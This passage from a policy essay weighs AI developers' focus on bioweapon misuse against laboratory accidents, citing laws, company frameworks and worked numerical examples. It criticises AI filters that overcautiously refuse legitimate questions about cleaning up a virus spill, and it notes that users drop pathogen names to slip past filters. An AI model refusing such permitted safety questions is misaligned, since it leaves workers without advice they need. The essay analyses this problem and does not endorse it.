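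Refusals also give users a reason to leave out details. A user who has learned that naming a pathogen triggers a block may write "a virus" next time. This might get her past the filter, but without the name, the model could not give her the right containment advice for that virus. Filters that react to alarming words would cause this problem most often with dangerous agents, where accurate safety advice matters most.

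METR counts refusals of scientific questions as a drawback of safeguards and argues that developers can reduce it by introducing safeguards early and refining them with customers' feedback. That feedback would be more useful for preventing accidents if developers recorded which blocked questions were about safety. Blocking a question about an exposure could affect somebody's treatment, which is more serious than the afternoon's delay a scientist may face when a drug design question is blocked.

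### A question after a spill

Suppose a technician drops a flask of cultured virus on the floor of a BSL-2 laboratory. The biosafety officer gets everyone out of the room and asks an AI model which disinfectant to use, how long to leave it on and when people can go back in.

A laboratory worker who asks an AI model how to clean up a virus spill has to name the virus to get a reliable answer, because alcohol works well against many viruses that have a fatty outer envelope but less well against many that don't. She also has to say how large the spill was and where it happened, because a large spill in the open is more serious than a few drops inside a cabinet. A filter that screens for dangerous agents and laboratory procedures may be more likely to flag this detailed question than a vague one.

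If the model answers correctly, the officer saves some time. If she is using Fable 5, her question may go to Opus 5 because it involves virology. That will probably make little difference, since choosing a standard disinfectant does not require the most capable model. If the service refuses, she can use her institution's spill plan, which she should already have.

The worst outcome for her may be a confident wrong answer. If the model tells staff to start wiping at once, they could go back in while droplets of virus are still in the air. A refusal that sent her to the spill plan would be safer. How much harm a refusal does therefore depends partly on how good the model's safety advice is, and the hazard scores on *LabSafety Bench* are a reason not to assume it is good.

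The harm a refusal does also depends on who is asking. The officer has a plan, a stock of disinfectant and colleagues she can call, while a hobbyist who spills a culture in his garage may have only his phone. A refusal would harm him more, although he is also the user a developer has least reason to trust.

Answering carries some misuse risk, because someone secretly growing a pathogen for an attack would also want to clean up a spill safely. That risk seems small, since laboratory manuals already explain decontamination and an attacker can read them before he starts. The officer can read the manuals too, but a refusal can still harm her because she did not choose when the spill would happen. She needs the answer while her colleagues are standing in the corridor wondering if they have been exposed.

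On balance, this favours answering questions about decontamination and exposure, even for agents that the developer won't help anyone grow. Users could invent a spill to get around the filter, but an answer limited to clean-up would give them little they could use. The developer would still need to test whether its model's clean-up advice was right and tell users to follow their institution's plan if they have one.

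## The argument for a division of labour

A developer can improve its model's advice on cleaning up a spill without anyone's permission. Most other parts of laboratory safety are outside its control, and there is a good argument that developers should leave them to others and concentrate on misuse. It has four premises:

1. Each party should work on the risks it can reduce at reasonable cost.
2. AI developers control requests and access to their models. They do not control laboratories.
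3. Other parties control laboratories and have the job of keeping them safe.
4. Misuse is the part of biological risk where developers' effort prevents the most harm.

If all four claims are true, developers should put most of their work on biological risk into preventing misuse. They could still do some work on accidents, such as testing their models' advice on spills, because only they can retrain the models if the advice is wrong.

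### Why the party with control should act

The first premise rests partly on the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. Nobody has a duty to do something they are unable to do, such as testing a safety cabinet through a chat window. But the principle rules out only duties to do the impossible. A developer could hire inspectors, so the principle doesn't settle whether it should.

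Comparative advantage, an idea from economics, gives more guidance. Suppose a developer's safety team would prevent ten harmful incidents a year by screening requests, or five by working on laboratory safety. A team of inspectors would prevent one a year by screening requests, or four by working on laboratory safety. The developer's team is better at both jobs. Even so, the two teams would prevent the most incidents, 14, if the developer's team screened requests and the inspectors worked on laboratory safety. They would prevent nine if both worked on laboratory safety, and six if they swapped jobs.

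Lawyers have a similar idea, the "cheapest cost avoider". Whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, which gives that party a reason to take the precaution. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, credits the idea to the law professor Guido Calabresi's book on the costs of accidents.

The cheapest cost avoider may not be the party that causes the harm. The online essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives the example of a steam train that sets fire to crops. If the cheapest way to prevent the fires is for the farmer to plant something less flammable, such as clover, it may make sense to put most of the liability on the farmer. Where liability should fall depends on who has the information and the control. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* gives a factory's information and control as the reasons for making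 it pay for its own pollution.

By this test, a laboratory's own institution should deal with a faulty safety cabinet, because a developer would first have to find out about the fault and then persuade somebody to act.

Misuse differs from accidents because the person in control of the laboratory may be planning the harm. An attacker knows his laboratory and could stop the work at any time, but he can't be relied on to do so. The precautions have to come from outsiders whose help he needs, such as a DNA supplier or an AI developer. An ordinary laboratory head, even a careless one, doesn't want her staff to get infected. This difference in motive is probably the best reason for developers to treat accidents and misuse differently. It is a weaker reason when the attacker works at a legitimate institution, because his employer can also stop him.

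### Expertise and blurred responsibility

Developers also have practical reasons to stay out of laboratory safety, one being that they mostly lack the expertise. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which deals with AI systems that carry out physical experiments, argues that equipment safety and biosecurity need separate controls because they prevent different harms. It discusses Chemist Eye, a system that monitors a laboratory workspace for hazards. Before anyone relies on such a system, somebody has to measure how often it misses a hazard and check how it connects to the equipment. People who build text filters would not necessarily know how to do this.

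The same paper discusses software limits that keep a machine within a safe range. These limits protect only against hazards that their designers thought to model, and they can't replace checks for contamination. The paper also warns that a laboratory could present its collision controls as a complete biosecurity policy, even though they do nothing to stop the release of a dangerous protocol. A customer could make the opposite mistake by treating a developer's approval as proof that its own laboratory is safe.

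Duplicated oversight could make this worse. If a developer starts asking about safety cabinets, the developer and the biosafety committee may each check them less carefully because each assumes the other has done so. This is a prediction about behaviour, and developers could reduce the danger by telling customers that approval does not certify their laboratories. But it is a reason to prefer one clearly responsible party over two that each check incompletely.

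The second premise, about what developers control, is mostly true, but the limits of their control do not exactly match the distinction between misuse and accidents. Developers control the safety advice in their models' answers and, in some automated laboratories, the instructions sent to the machines. Defenders of the division can accept this. They would say that a developer should make its own product work properly, which is a much smaller task than supervising a laboratory.

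### What suppliers owe for the work they make possible

A developer that makes hazardous work easier may owe something to the people that work puts at risk, even if it does not directly control the laboratory. Iris Marion Young gives a philosophical basis for this objection in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). Her main example is the clothing industry, in which the American retailer J.C. Penney was several contracts away from the people who sewed its clothes. It bought the clothes through an American importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised a chain of factories, which gave some of the work to people in their homes.

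Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, a party is responsible for a harm if its voluntary actions caused the harm and it knew enough about the situation. This model suits a factory manager who breaks the law, but not a retailer that never met the workers. Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for helping to change it, including people who have done nothing blameworthy. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together.

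Like the retailer, an AI developer may be several steps away from the people at risk. It sells access to a university, the university gives a laboratory head an account, and she adds a student who works with live virus. If the student gets infected, the developer would usually be hard to blame. But if AI leads to more work with live virus, as GovAI expects, Young's model suggests that the developer shares some responsibility for making that work safer.

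Young's model does not fit accidents perfectly, because she was writing about injustice, by which she meant social arrangements that expose large groups of people to domination or deprivation. A junior technician who can't afford to refuse work in a badly ventilated room might belong to such a group, but a senior scientist who knowingly takes a risk would not. Young also says that responsibility varies with a party's power to influence the system, and she leaves open how people should divide their limited time among the many injustices they contribute to. A developer could therefore accept her whole argument and still spend most of its effort on misuse, though it would find it harder to justify spending none on accidents.

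Chemical suppliers already accept duties of this kind through "product stewardship", which means taking some responsibility for what happens to their products after sale. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Guiding Principles* (2025) commit companies to work with customers to foster the safe and secure use, transport and disposal of chemicals. Because the industry wrote these commitments itself, they are better evidence of what suppliers think they can do than of what they do in practice.

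European law makes some of these duties compulsory for diisocyanates, a group of industrial chemicals used to make polyurethane foams and coatings. Since 24 August 2023, people have needed adequate training before using them at work. According to *Regulation on the restriction of diisocyanates*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), the supplier must print this requirement on the packaging and make sure that training materials and courses are available. The employer must document that each worker has completed the training, and workers must repeat it at least every five years. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/1149* (2020) exempts products that contain less than 0.1% diisocyanates by weight.

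These rules give the supplier a duty to people in workplaces it does not control, but they also divide the labour. The supplier provides the warning and the course, which it can do once for thousands of customers, and the employer does what requires someone on site. An AI developer could similarly build accurate safety information into its model's answers.

American courts have sometimes required manufacturers to warn about dangers that come from another company's parts. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a Supreme Court case about a company that sold turbines without asbestos. Another manufacturer's asbestos gaskets were later added, and exposed workers sued the turbine maker for failing to warn them. The Court held that the turbine maker could be responsible, partly because it would often be better able to warn of the danger than the parts maker.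 Sharkey argues that an AI developer could likewise be liable for a danger somebody else introduces, if it had reason to know about the danger.

The comparison has limits. The Court was applying maritime law, and it confined the duty to cases where the maker had no reason to think that users would realise the danger. The case for a warning is therefore stronger for a beginner in a garage, who may not know that his virus can infect him, than for a virologist, who already knows. American courts have also not settled whether to treat AI models as products, although Sharkey argues that they should.

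Defenders of the division can also point out that a diisocyanate is itself dangerous, whereas a model provides only information and the virus comes from another source. This reply is stronger for a general chatbot than for a model like GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI trained and sells for laboratory research. A company that markets a product for a hazardous activity can foresee the hazards. Chan and colleagues argue for responsibilities proportionate to a model's capabilities, which would allow for this difference. On balance, the objection supports a duty to inform and to test safety advice, at least for the more specialised models, but not a duty to supervise laboratories.

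### When nobody is doing the other half of the job

A division of labour works only if the other parties do their share. The third premise fits a well-run university much better than it fits a private laboratory outside specialist oversight or a hobbyist's garage. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that the same biosecurity policies should apply to research inside and outside government-supported institutions.

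Even where the law covers a laboratory, the authorities may lack the staff or money to enforce it. Young describes the same problem in the clothing industry, where some governments have never had a public sector strong enough to monitor working conditions. OpenAI now offers GPT-Rosalind worldwide, so some customers may work in countries where nobody inspects laboratories regularly.

One reply is that governments should fix these gaps themselves. Unlike an AI company, a legislature can give inspectors the power to enter a laboratory. If developers offered a substitute, politicians might feel less pressure to act. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* doubts that self-regulation from start to finish is suitable for the biosecurity risks of AI models trained on pathogen data. Defenders of this reply could extend that doubt to accidents and argue that asking developers to fill the gaps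 would only replace one kind of self-regulation with another.

That is a good reason to want better laws, but new laws can take years, so they are less help to a technician who works in an uninspected laboratory today. If a developer could identify such laboratories with few resources, the possibility of future laws would be a poor reason not to do so.

But a gap in oversight does not by itself show that developers should fill it. In the earlier example, the developer's team could prevent ten incidents by screening requests or five by working on laboratory safety. If the inspectors disappeared, more incidents would happen, but the developer's options would be the same, so screening would still be its best choice. That choice could change if the inspectors had been preventing the incidents that are easiest to prevent, because the developer could then prevent some of those instead. It could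 also change if further screening brings diminishing returns.

### How much harm misuse safeguards prevent

The case for putting misuse first rests on the possible size of an attack and on the developer's position in the chain. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that biological weapons have been getting cheaper and easier to make for decades. The American programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with fewer than two dozen technical members, tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax as weapons. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, using DNA fragments ordered by mail.

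Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, and the Canadians were experts who made a virus for medical research, a much smaller task than making and delivering a weapon. Still, these examples support the view that some of the difficult steps no longer require large programmes. CSIS calls safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis two critical choke points, but adds that no single measure is sufficient.

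Developers also have a special responsibility for their own models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reports that companies used to argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous biological abilities. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have such abilities, so their safety claims depended on blocking misuse and preventing theft of the models. If those safeguards fail, a biosafety committee can't make up for them.

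The ranking of misuse above accidents is harder to establish because it depends on estimates of very rare events. Suppose an attack would kill a million people and a developer's safeguards make it a tenth less likely. If the chance of an attack would otherwise be one in 1,000 each year, the safeguards save 100 lives a year on average. If the chance is one in a million, they save an average of one life every ten years. A modest programme that prevented one fatal laboratory accident a year would do much less good than the safeguards in the first case but more in the second. Nobody has enough experience of such attacks to say with confidence which case is closer to the truth.

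GovAI regards laboratory accidents as more frequent than misuse but usually less serious. It wants more attention to biosafety, but not as a replacement for measures against catastrophic misuse. People who worry more about accidents can add that these may also cause catastrophes, because a laboratory could release a dangerous virus by mistake. Defenders of the focus on misuse reply that an attacker can choose an agent that spreads easily and release it where it will do the most damage. Most laboratories work with less dangerous agents, and their accidents seldom happen at a time when they would do as much harm.

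Defenders can also make this argument if misuse is the smaller risk overall, as long as they show that developers can reduce it more for the same effort. Suppose accidents caused twice as much expected harm as misuse, but the same effort by a developer could prevent 10% of the harm from misuse or only 1% of the harm from accidents. Working on misuse would still prevent five times as much harm.

The AI Lab Watch post also challenges this part of the case. It treats misuse through companies' own services as a relatively small problem, partly because people can turn to open-weight models, stolen models or models with weak safeguards. The post gives priority to preventing theft of models and to misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and does not conclude that developers should work on laboratory accidents. Open-weight models would also weaken any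 attempt to influence laboratory safety through access to AI, since a careless laboratory could use one as easily as an attacker could.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproven. It is most convincing for closed models well ahead of the alternatives, where a block is hardest to get around, and least convincing for routine biology help that many models can provide.

### Measures that reduce both risks

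Even if developers should concentrate on misuse, it may be difficult to separate that work from preventing accidents. CSET describes a single pathway in which people acquire funding and materials and then carry out the physical work. It can end in either a deliberate release or an accidental breach of containment, so precautions along the way can affect both outcomes. GovAI lists several precautions that each mainly address one risk but also help with the other.

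| Measure | Main purpose | How it helps with the other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking dangerous materials | Preventing misuse | Staff know which hazards they have and where they are |
| Controlling who has access | Preventing misuse | People without training stay away from the materials |
| Safety training | Preventing accidents | Staff are more likely to recognise work that breaks the rules |
| Reporting near misses | Preventing accidents | An investigation may uncover unauthorised work |
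| Physical containment | Preventing accidents | Dangerous materials are harder to remove |

A laboratory would gain little by splitting these measures between an accident team and a misuse team. If a vial is missing from the freezer, someone has to look for it before knowing whether a thief took it or a colleague misplaced it.

Defenders can reply that they want to divide the work between organisations, and that an institution can keep one inventory for both purposes while the developer runs its filters. The overlap may even strengthen their case, because an institution that already has to track its materials and train its staff can reduce both risks with little extra work, whereas a developer would have to start from nothing.

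This reply is convincing about who should run the inventory, but a developer that cares only about misuse still has a reason to care whether the inventory exists. When OpenAI approves an institution for GPT-Rosalind, it relies on that institution to guard against misuse by its own staff, and an institution may not be able to do so if it doesn't know who can open its freezers. Some facts about laboratory practice are therefore relevant to misuse as well as accidents, and a developer could consider them without taking on a new mission.

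Sometimes a measure that reduces the risk of accidents increases the risk of misuse. A biohazard sign on a door protects cleaners, but it shows a thief where to look. Training reduces mistakes, but it makes a malicious employee more capable. A detailed report of an accident helps other laboratories avoid it, but may reveal how to do a dangerous experiment. Somebody has to weigh both risks in these cases, and a team whose only job was to prevent misuse would have little reason to put up the sign.

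Such a team might also judge its filter only by how much dangerous information it blocked, and so block advice on cleaning up a virus spill. Defenders can reasonably say that the division of labour allows exceptions, and that a misuse team can ask a biosafety officer which answers not to block. This works only if someone at the company is responsible for asking.

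## The streetlight objection: working only on what can be controlled

The streetlight objection is that AI developers work on misuse because they can see and control it, without having compared it with the alternatives. If nobody at a company is responsible for asking about laboratory accidents, the company may have considered that work and decided its effort was better spent on misuse. Or it may never have considered it, because its staff already had tools for screening requests and vetting customers.

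The streetlight objection gets its name from an old joke. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks if he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this "the drunkard's search" and treated it as a common failing in research. Most people now call it the streetlight effect, which means looking only where it is easiest to look.

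Kaplan also described a "law of the instrument": a small boy with a hammer will find that everything he runs into needs pounding. A company whose main tool is a filter could similarly come to treat biological risk as a problem of harmful requests.

### When the lamp is the right place to look

Looking under the lamp sometimes makes sense. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the key is under the lamp and an 80% chance that it is in the dark park. One look in the right place will find the key 90% of the time under the lamp but only 10% of the time in the park.

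The chance of finding the key with one look in a place is the chance that it is there, multiplied by the chance of spotting it if it is. Under the lamp this is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and in the park it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The man should therefore start under the lamp, even though the key is four times as likely to be in the park.

If he finds nothing, the park becomes the better choice. The chance that the key is under the lamp falls from 20% to about 2%, because he would probably have seen it. A second look there would have about a 2% chance of finding the key, compared with about 10% for a look in the park. If the looks are independent, he should look in the park 15 times before he tries the lamp again. Together with the first look under the lamp, those 15 looks would give him an 82% chance of finding the key. If he spent all 16 looks under the lamp, his chance would be at most 20%.

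The drunk man's mistake is to keep searching under the lamp without asking what he could achieve elsewhere. Someone who reasonably prioritizes tractable problems may start in the same place, but they compare the likely results of each option and move when another looks better.

Working on problems that are within reach can also help people work on harder ones later. *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, points out that scientists, unlike the drunk in the streetlight story, build technology. Someone who needed night-vision goggles to search a dark park would do better to assemble them under a streetlight, where he could see the screws.

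Suppose that after his first failed look, the man can fetch a torch in the time it takes to look three times, and that the torch raises his chance of spotting a key in the park from 10% to 50% per look. If he has time for four more looks, he would find the key about 34% of the time without the torch, and about 49% of the time if he fetched the torch and looked once.

AI developers can make this defence only if they use their tools to learn about accidents. A company that already vets laboratories or studies how novices use its models could do that at little extra cost. There is little evidence that developers do so. The randomised trial of novices, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, did not report on safety errors.

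### Dividing effort between two risks

In the streetlight story, the key is in only one place, but misuse and accidents are both real risks, so a developer has to decide how much effort to give each. In an invented example, the expected harm is 60 from misuse and 40 from accidents, on a common scale. Each unit of effort on misuse halves the remaining misuse risk, and each unit on accidents removes 20% of the remaining accident risk.

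| Harm removed by each successive unit | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If spent on misuse | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| If spent on accidents | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

The developer should spend its first two units on misuse, which removes 45. The third should go to accidents, where it would remove 8, compared with 7.5 if spent on misuse. This is true even though misuse was the larger risk at the start and each unit spent on it removes a larger share of the remaining risk.

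With three units to spend, ignoring accidents would be a tiny mistake, since the two choices differ by only 0.5. The mistake grows with the budget. With six units, a developer that split them equally would leave 28 of the original 100, while one that spent them all on misuse would leave 41.

The result depends heavily on how much a developer can reduce accident risk. If the first unit put into accidents removed only 5% of that risk (a reduction of 2), the developer should put its first four units into misuse. The result also depends on how much of the misuse risk the developer can reach. If half of that risk came from people using other companies' open-weight models, the first unit put into misuse would remove 15 and the second only 7.5, so the second unit should go to accidents instead.

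The example also assumes that nobody else changes their behavior in response, and that effort on one risk doesn't affect the other. The second assumption is doubtful, since many precautions reduce both risks. Adding up expected harm treats a small chance of a million deaths as equivalent to a proportionally larger chance of a few. Someone who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight would keep working on misuse for longer, although the same weight would apply to an accidental pandemic.

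The evidence is mixed on whether developers have reached their third unit. The *RefusalBench* results suggest that making refusals stricter brings poor returns. But making them more accurate could still prevent a good deal of misuse, because models still fail to refuse many requests that conceal a hazard. On the accident side, a first unit may be easy if the developer spends it on something it controls, such as testing its model's safety advice.

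### GovAI's case for looking at accidents

The streetlight objection also needs some reason to think that a substantial part of the harm lies outside the light. According to GovAI, assessments of biological risk from AI have so far largely focused on intentional misuse and on ways to prevent it. GovAI bases its case for paying more attention to biosafety on three observations:

1. Laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of biological harm.
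2. AI is making people more capable of advanced biological work and increasing the number who attempt it, which may raise the total risk of accidents.
3. By making such work less centralised, AI may increase the number of grey zone actors.

Accident records, though incomplete, support the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker because the novice trial could not show how many people AI draws into laboratory work. The growth in grey zone actors is mostly a forecast, and GovAI presents it as one.

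None of this shows that AI developers are looking in the wrong place. GovAI addresses policymakers and researchers, who can change laboratory rules in ways that a software company can't. A risk can be large and neglected even if a particular company has no good way to reduce it. In the search example, if you would find the key only 1% of the time by searching the park, even a second search under the lamp would be better.

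People outside the AI companies have also put misuse first. A policy brief from Center for Health Security (2025), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of a malicious actor who uses future AI to design a more transmissible or more lethal pathogen, and calls for governance to prevent global mass-casualty events. The centre doesn't run a chatbot, so it has no filter of its own to bias it towards this view. Its position therefore makes it less likely that developers chose misuse merely because it suited their tools. The brief isn't independent confirmation, though, because it mentions that all the major AI companies have emphasised these threats.

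*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI and scientific discovery, warns about both malicious use and deployments that increase the risk of accidents. It goes into detail about how AI could make expertise more accessible and speed up the design of proteins, toxins and pathogens, but says much less about how an accident would happen.

A shortage of data may help keep attention on misuse. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* presents a model in which data about an attractive but second-best project discourages people from exploring others. In a laboratory experiment, revealing the value of such a project lowered participants' payoffs and led to fewer breakthroughs, because free-riding reduced the amount of new data they produced. The paper also tests the theory on research into the genetic origins of human diseases.

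AI companies may face a similar temptation. They can compare their models on tests of virology troubleshooting or refusals, but they have no such figures for laboratory safety errors. The first company to pay for those figures would bear the whole cost, and its competitors could read the results for free. This is only an analogy, since the experiment did not involve AI safety. If it holds, joint funding through the Frontier Model Forum would help.

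### Which biological risks the laws name

Lawmakers can also direct developers' attention, because developers have to assess the risks the law defines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and the legal definition of that term largely determines what the frameworks must cover.

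The text of the Californian law is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or which causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

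- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

*SB 53*, a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, gives the same definition. So does *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Assembly bill that amended New York's law.

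The earlier version of New York's frontier AI law used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That version also banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amended law lowered the casualty threshold and dropped the ban. In both versions, the biological part of the definition concerned weapons.

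The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider, including the risk of enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". This includes lowering barriers for malicious actors, or increasing the potential impact achieved, in the design, release and use of "related weapons or materials", among other stages.

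The rest of the Code makes it hard for a company to defend reading that second sentence as limiting the whole entry to malicious actors. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a list that is not exhaustive, and its definitions also cover other grammatical forms of a word, so "this includes" should work the same way. The Code also gives "risks of major accidents" as an example of what signatories should draw on when they look for further risks. It lists possible sources of risk that need no malicious user, such as unreliable performance, invented information and the ability to control physical systems.

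The Code applies only to "systemic" risks, though. These must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, so the infection of a single technician would not qualify.

Suppose an advanced model gave expert-level help with the biological work behind each of the events below. The laws would probably treat them as follows.

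| Event | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with a biological weapon kills 100 people | Within the definition | Within the CBRN entry |
| A leak from a secret weapons project kills 100 people | Within the definition, because the model helped to create a weapon | Within the CBRN entry, as weapons development or as an accident |
| A leak from vaccine research kills 100 people | Outside the weapons clause | Within the CBRN entry as an accident, if the risk is systemic |
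| One technician catches the virus she works with | Too small | Too small |

Nearly every accident in the records belongs in the last row. A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave out a needlestick, and a spill doesn't show that a developer has neglected a catastrophe. The leak from vaccine research is harder to leave out, because it kills as many people as the attack, with the same help from the model. Yet in the two American states, the weapons clause doesn't require the developer to assess it.

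Lawmakers could defend focusing on weapons rather than lab accidents by pointing out that a model is more clearly to blame for helping a weapon-maker than for helping a legitimate scientist whose biosafety cabinet then fails. They might also doubt that developers could do much to prevent such a failure. These arguments are about blame and control, and they don't show that an accidental leak is less likely or less harmful than an attack.

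The Californian legislature's findings do refer to catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions". A malfunction here appears to mean a fault in the AI system, such as a model escaping human control, rather than a technician's mistake or a worn seal. The definition could apply if an AI agent running an automated laboratory evaded its user's control and released a virus.

These definitions may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but "catastrophic risk" is not on that list. Starting in 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report with any updates it recommends to the law as a whole. It could propose adding accidents, though the legislature would presumably have to agree.

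### Which biological risks the companies name

The companies' own frameworks also concentrate on weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main policy on severe risks, took effect in July. Anthropic's version history (2026) describes one of the policy's thresholds as "novel chemical/biological weapons production" and records that the company revised it in May to more closely match the threat it was worried about. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyses the February 2026 version, Anthropic commits to certain protections once its models reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers, access controls and security controls, all of which the company can operate without entering a laboratory.

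OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company prepares for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. Biological and chemical capabilities are one of the three areas it tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

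OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable comes close to looking only under the streetlight. The reason is practical: a company that can't measure a danger can't tell when a model needs stronger safeguards. But people may fail to measure a large risk just because nobody has paid for the work. Novices' safety errors are an example, since researchers could count them.

Other criteria besides measurability would also tend to exclude accidents. Most accidents are not severe on this scale, and OpenAI could argue that the danger isn't new, because laboratories were releasing pathogens long before chatbots existed. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out routine accidents, and neither depends on how easily the risk can be measured. They are weaker grounds for leaving out a pandemic that starts with an accident in a laboratory that could not have done the work without AI.

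OpenAI also keeps separate "research categories" for emerging risks that it understands less well, so it has a place for risks it can't yet measure. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. That suggests it narrowed the list deliberately, which is some evidence that it considered what to leave out.

The way a company sorts its safeguards can also hide a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the same framework, describes safeguards against misuse, safeguards against misalignment, and security controls. An honest customer who follows a model's advice and infects a colleague has not misused the model or stolen it, and the model may have done exactly what she asked. Someone planning under those headings could cover each one carefully and still miss her case.

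European wording has started to appear in company documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists CBRN risks among its systemic risk categories, and its definition of cyber offence follows the Code almost word for word. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which METR hosts, repeats the phrase "attacks or accidents". Copying a phrase is easy. A company would give better evidence that it takes accidents seriously by writing out a scenario in which nobody meant any harm and testing whether its model made that scenario more likely.

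Even the Commission can overlook the word "accidents". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the Commission's press release announcing the Code gave "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as its example of a biological risk.

### The problem of many hands

A risk can also go unmanaged when every party does its own job properly. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought it was a mistake to put all the responsibility on whoever was at the top, or to spread it over the whole group, which can leave nobody in particular accountable. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed and whether that person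 had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

Thompson was mainly concerned with judging people for what a government had done. The same difficulty can arise before anything has gone wrong, when several organisations each look after part of a risk. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, which makes one accident a year on average. AI models then help all of them do 50% more work with live virus, with the same chance of an accident per experiment. Each laboratory's risk rises to 0.15% a year, an increase its biosafety committee would probably regard as negligible, but across all the laboratories this adds an average of one serious accident every two years.

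Nobody in this example has behaved badly. The committees approved safe projects, the DNA suppliers screened their orders, and the developer answered legitimate questions from vetted customers. Each could truthfully say it had managed its own part of the risk. The increase is visible only in the total across laboratories, and none of these parties is responsible for tracking that total.

Calling the risk a shared responsibility doesn't solve this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a 2022 WHO framework that assigns responsibility for biological risk to scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations. The framework is probably right about who can help, but its list is too broad for a technician to learn from it who is watching the total number of accidents.

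One reply is that naming a risk in a law doesn't give developers control over it. If California added accidents to its definition, OpenAI still couldn't test a safety cabinet. It would have to add a section on accidents to its framework, and readers might wrongly conclude that someone was now dealing with them. The change might also have little effect, because the law excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form, and much of the advice a virologist needs is in manuals and papers.

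This reply is right about cabinets but less convincing about the extra accident every two years, where the problem is that nobody is looking. A developer already holds some of the relevant information. Anthropic has searched its users' activity for state-linked biology research, so it could presumably also estimate whether its customers were doing more work with live virus than a year ago. It would not need any control over their laboratories.

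Another reply is that other bodies are already responsible for much of the risk. A developer can fairly say this of a well-regulated university, whose existing safety duties also cover any extra experiments that AI leads it to do.

The reply fails for laboratories that have no specialist overseer, and it doesn't fully answer the problem of the total either. The Federal Select Agent Program counts releases each year, but only of the agents on its list, and it has no obvious way to tell how many of them involved AI. A developer knows how its own customers use its models but doesn't hear about their accidents. A public health agency could combine the two kinds of information, and it would be a better choice than any one company because it could ask all of them. The reports that California and New York require by law wouldn't help it much, because they cover a model's intended uses and catastrophic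 risks, not a gradual rise in ordinary laboratory accidents.

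## Using conditions of access to reach laboratory practice

An AI developer could refuse to sell its best biology model to laboratories that haven't tested their safety cabinets, though it can't order them to do the tests. Its influence would last only as long as those laboratories wanted the model. In the United States, no overarching federal law backs biosafety rules with legal penalties outside the Federal Select Agent Program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). A condition of access might still influence a private laboratory outside that programme.

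### GovAI's four proposals

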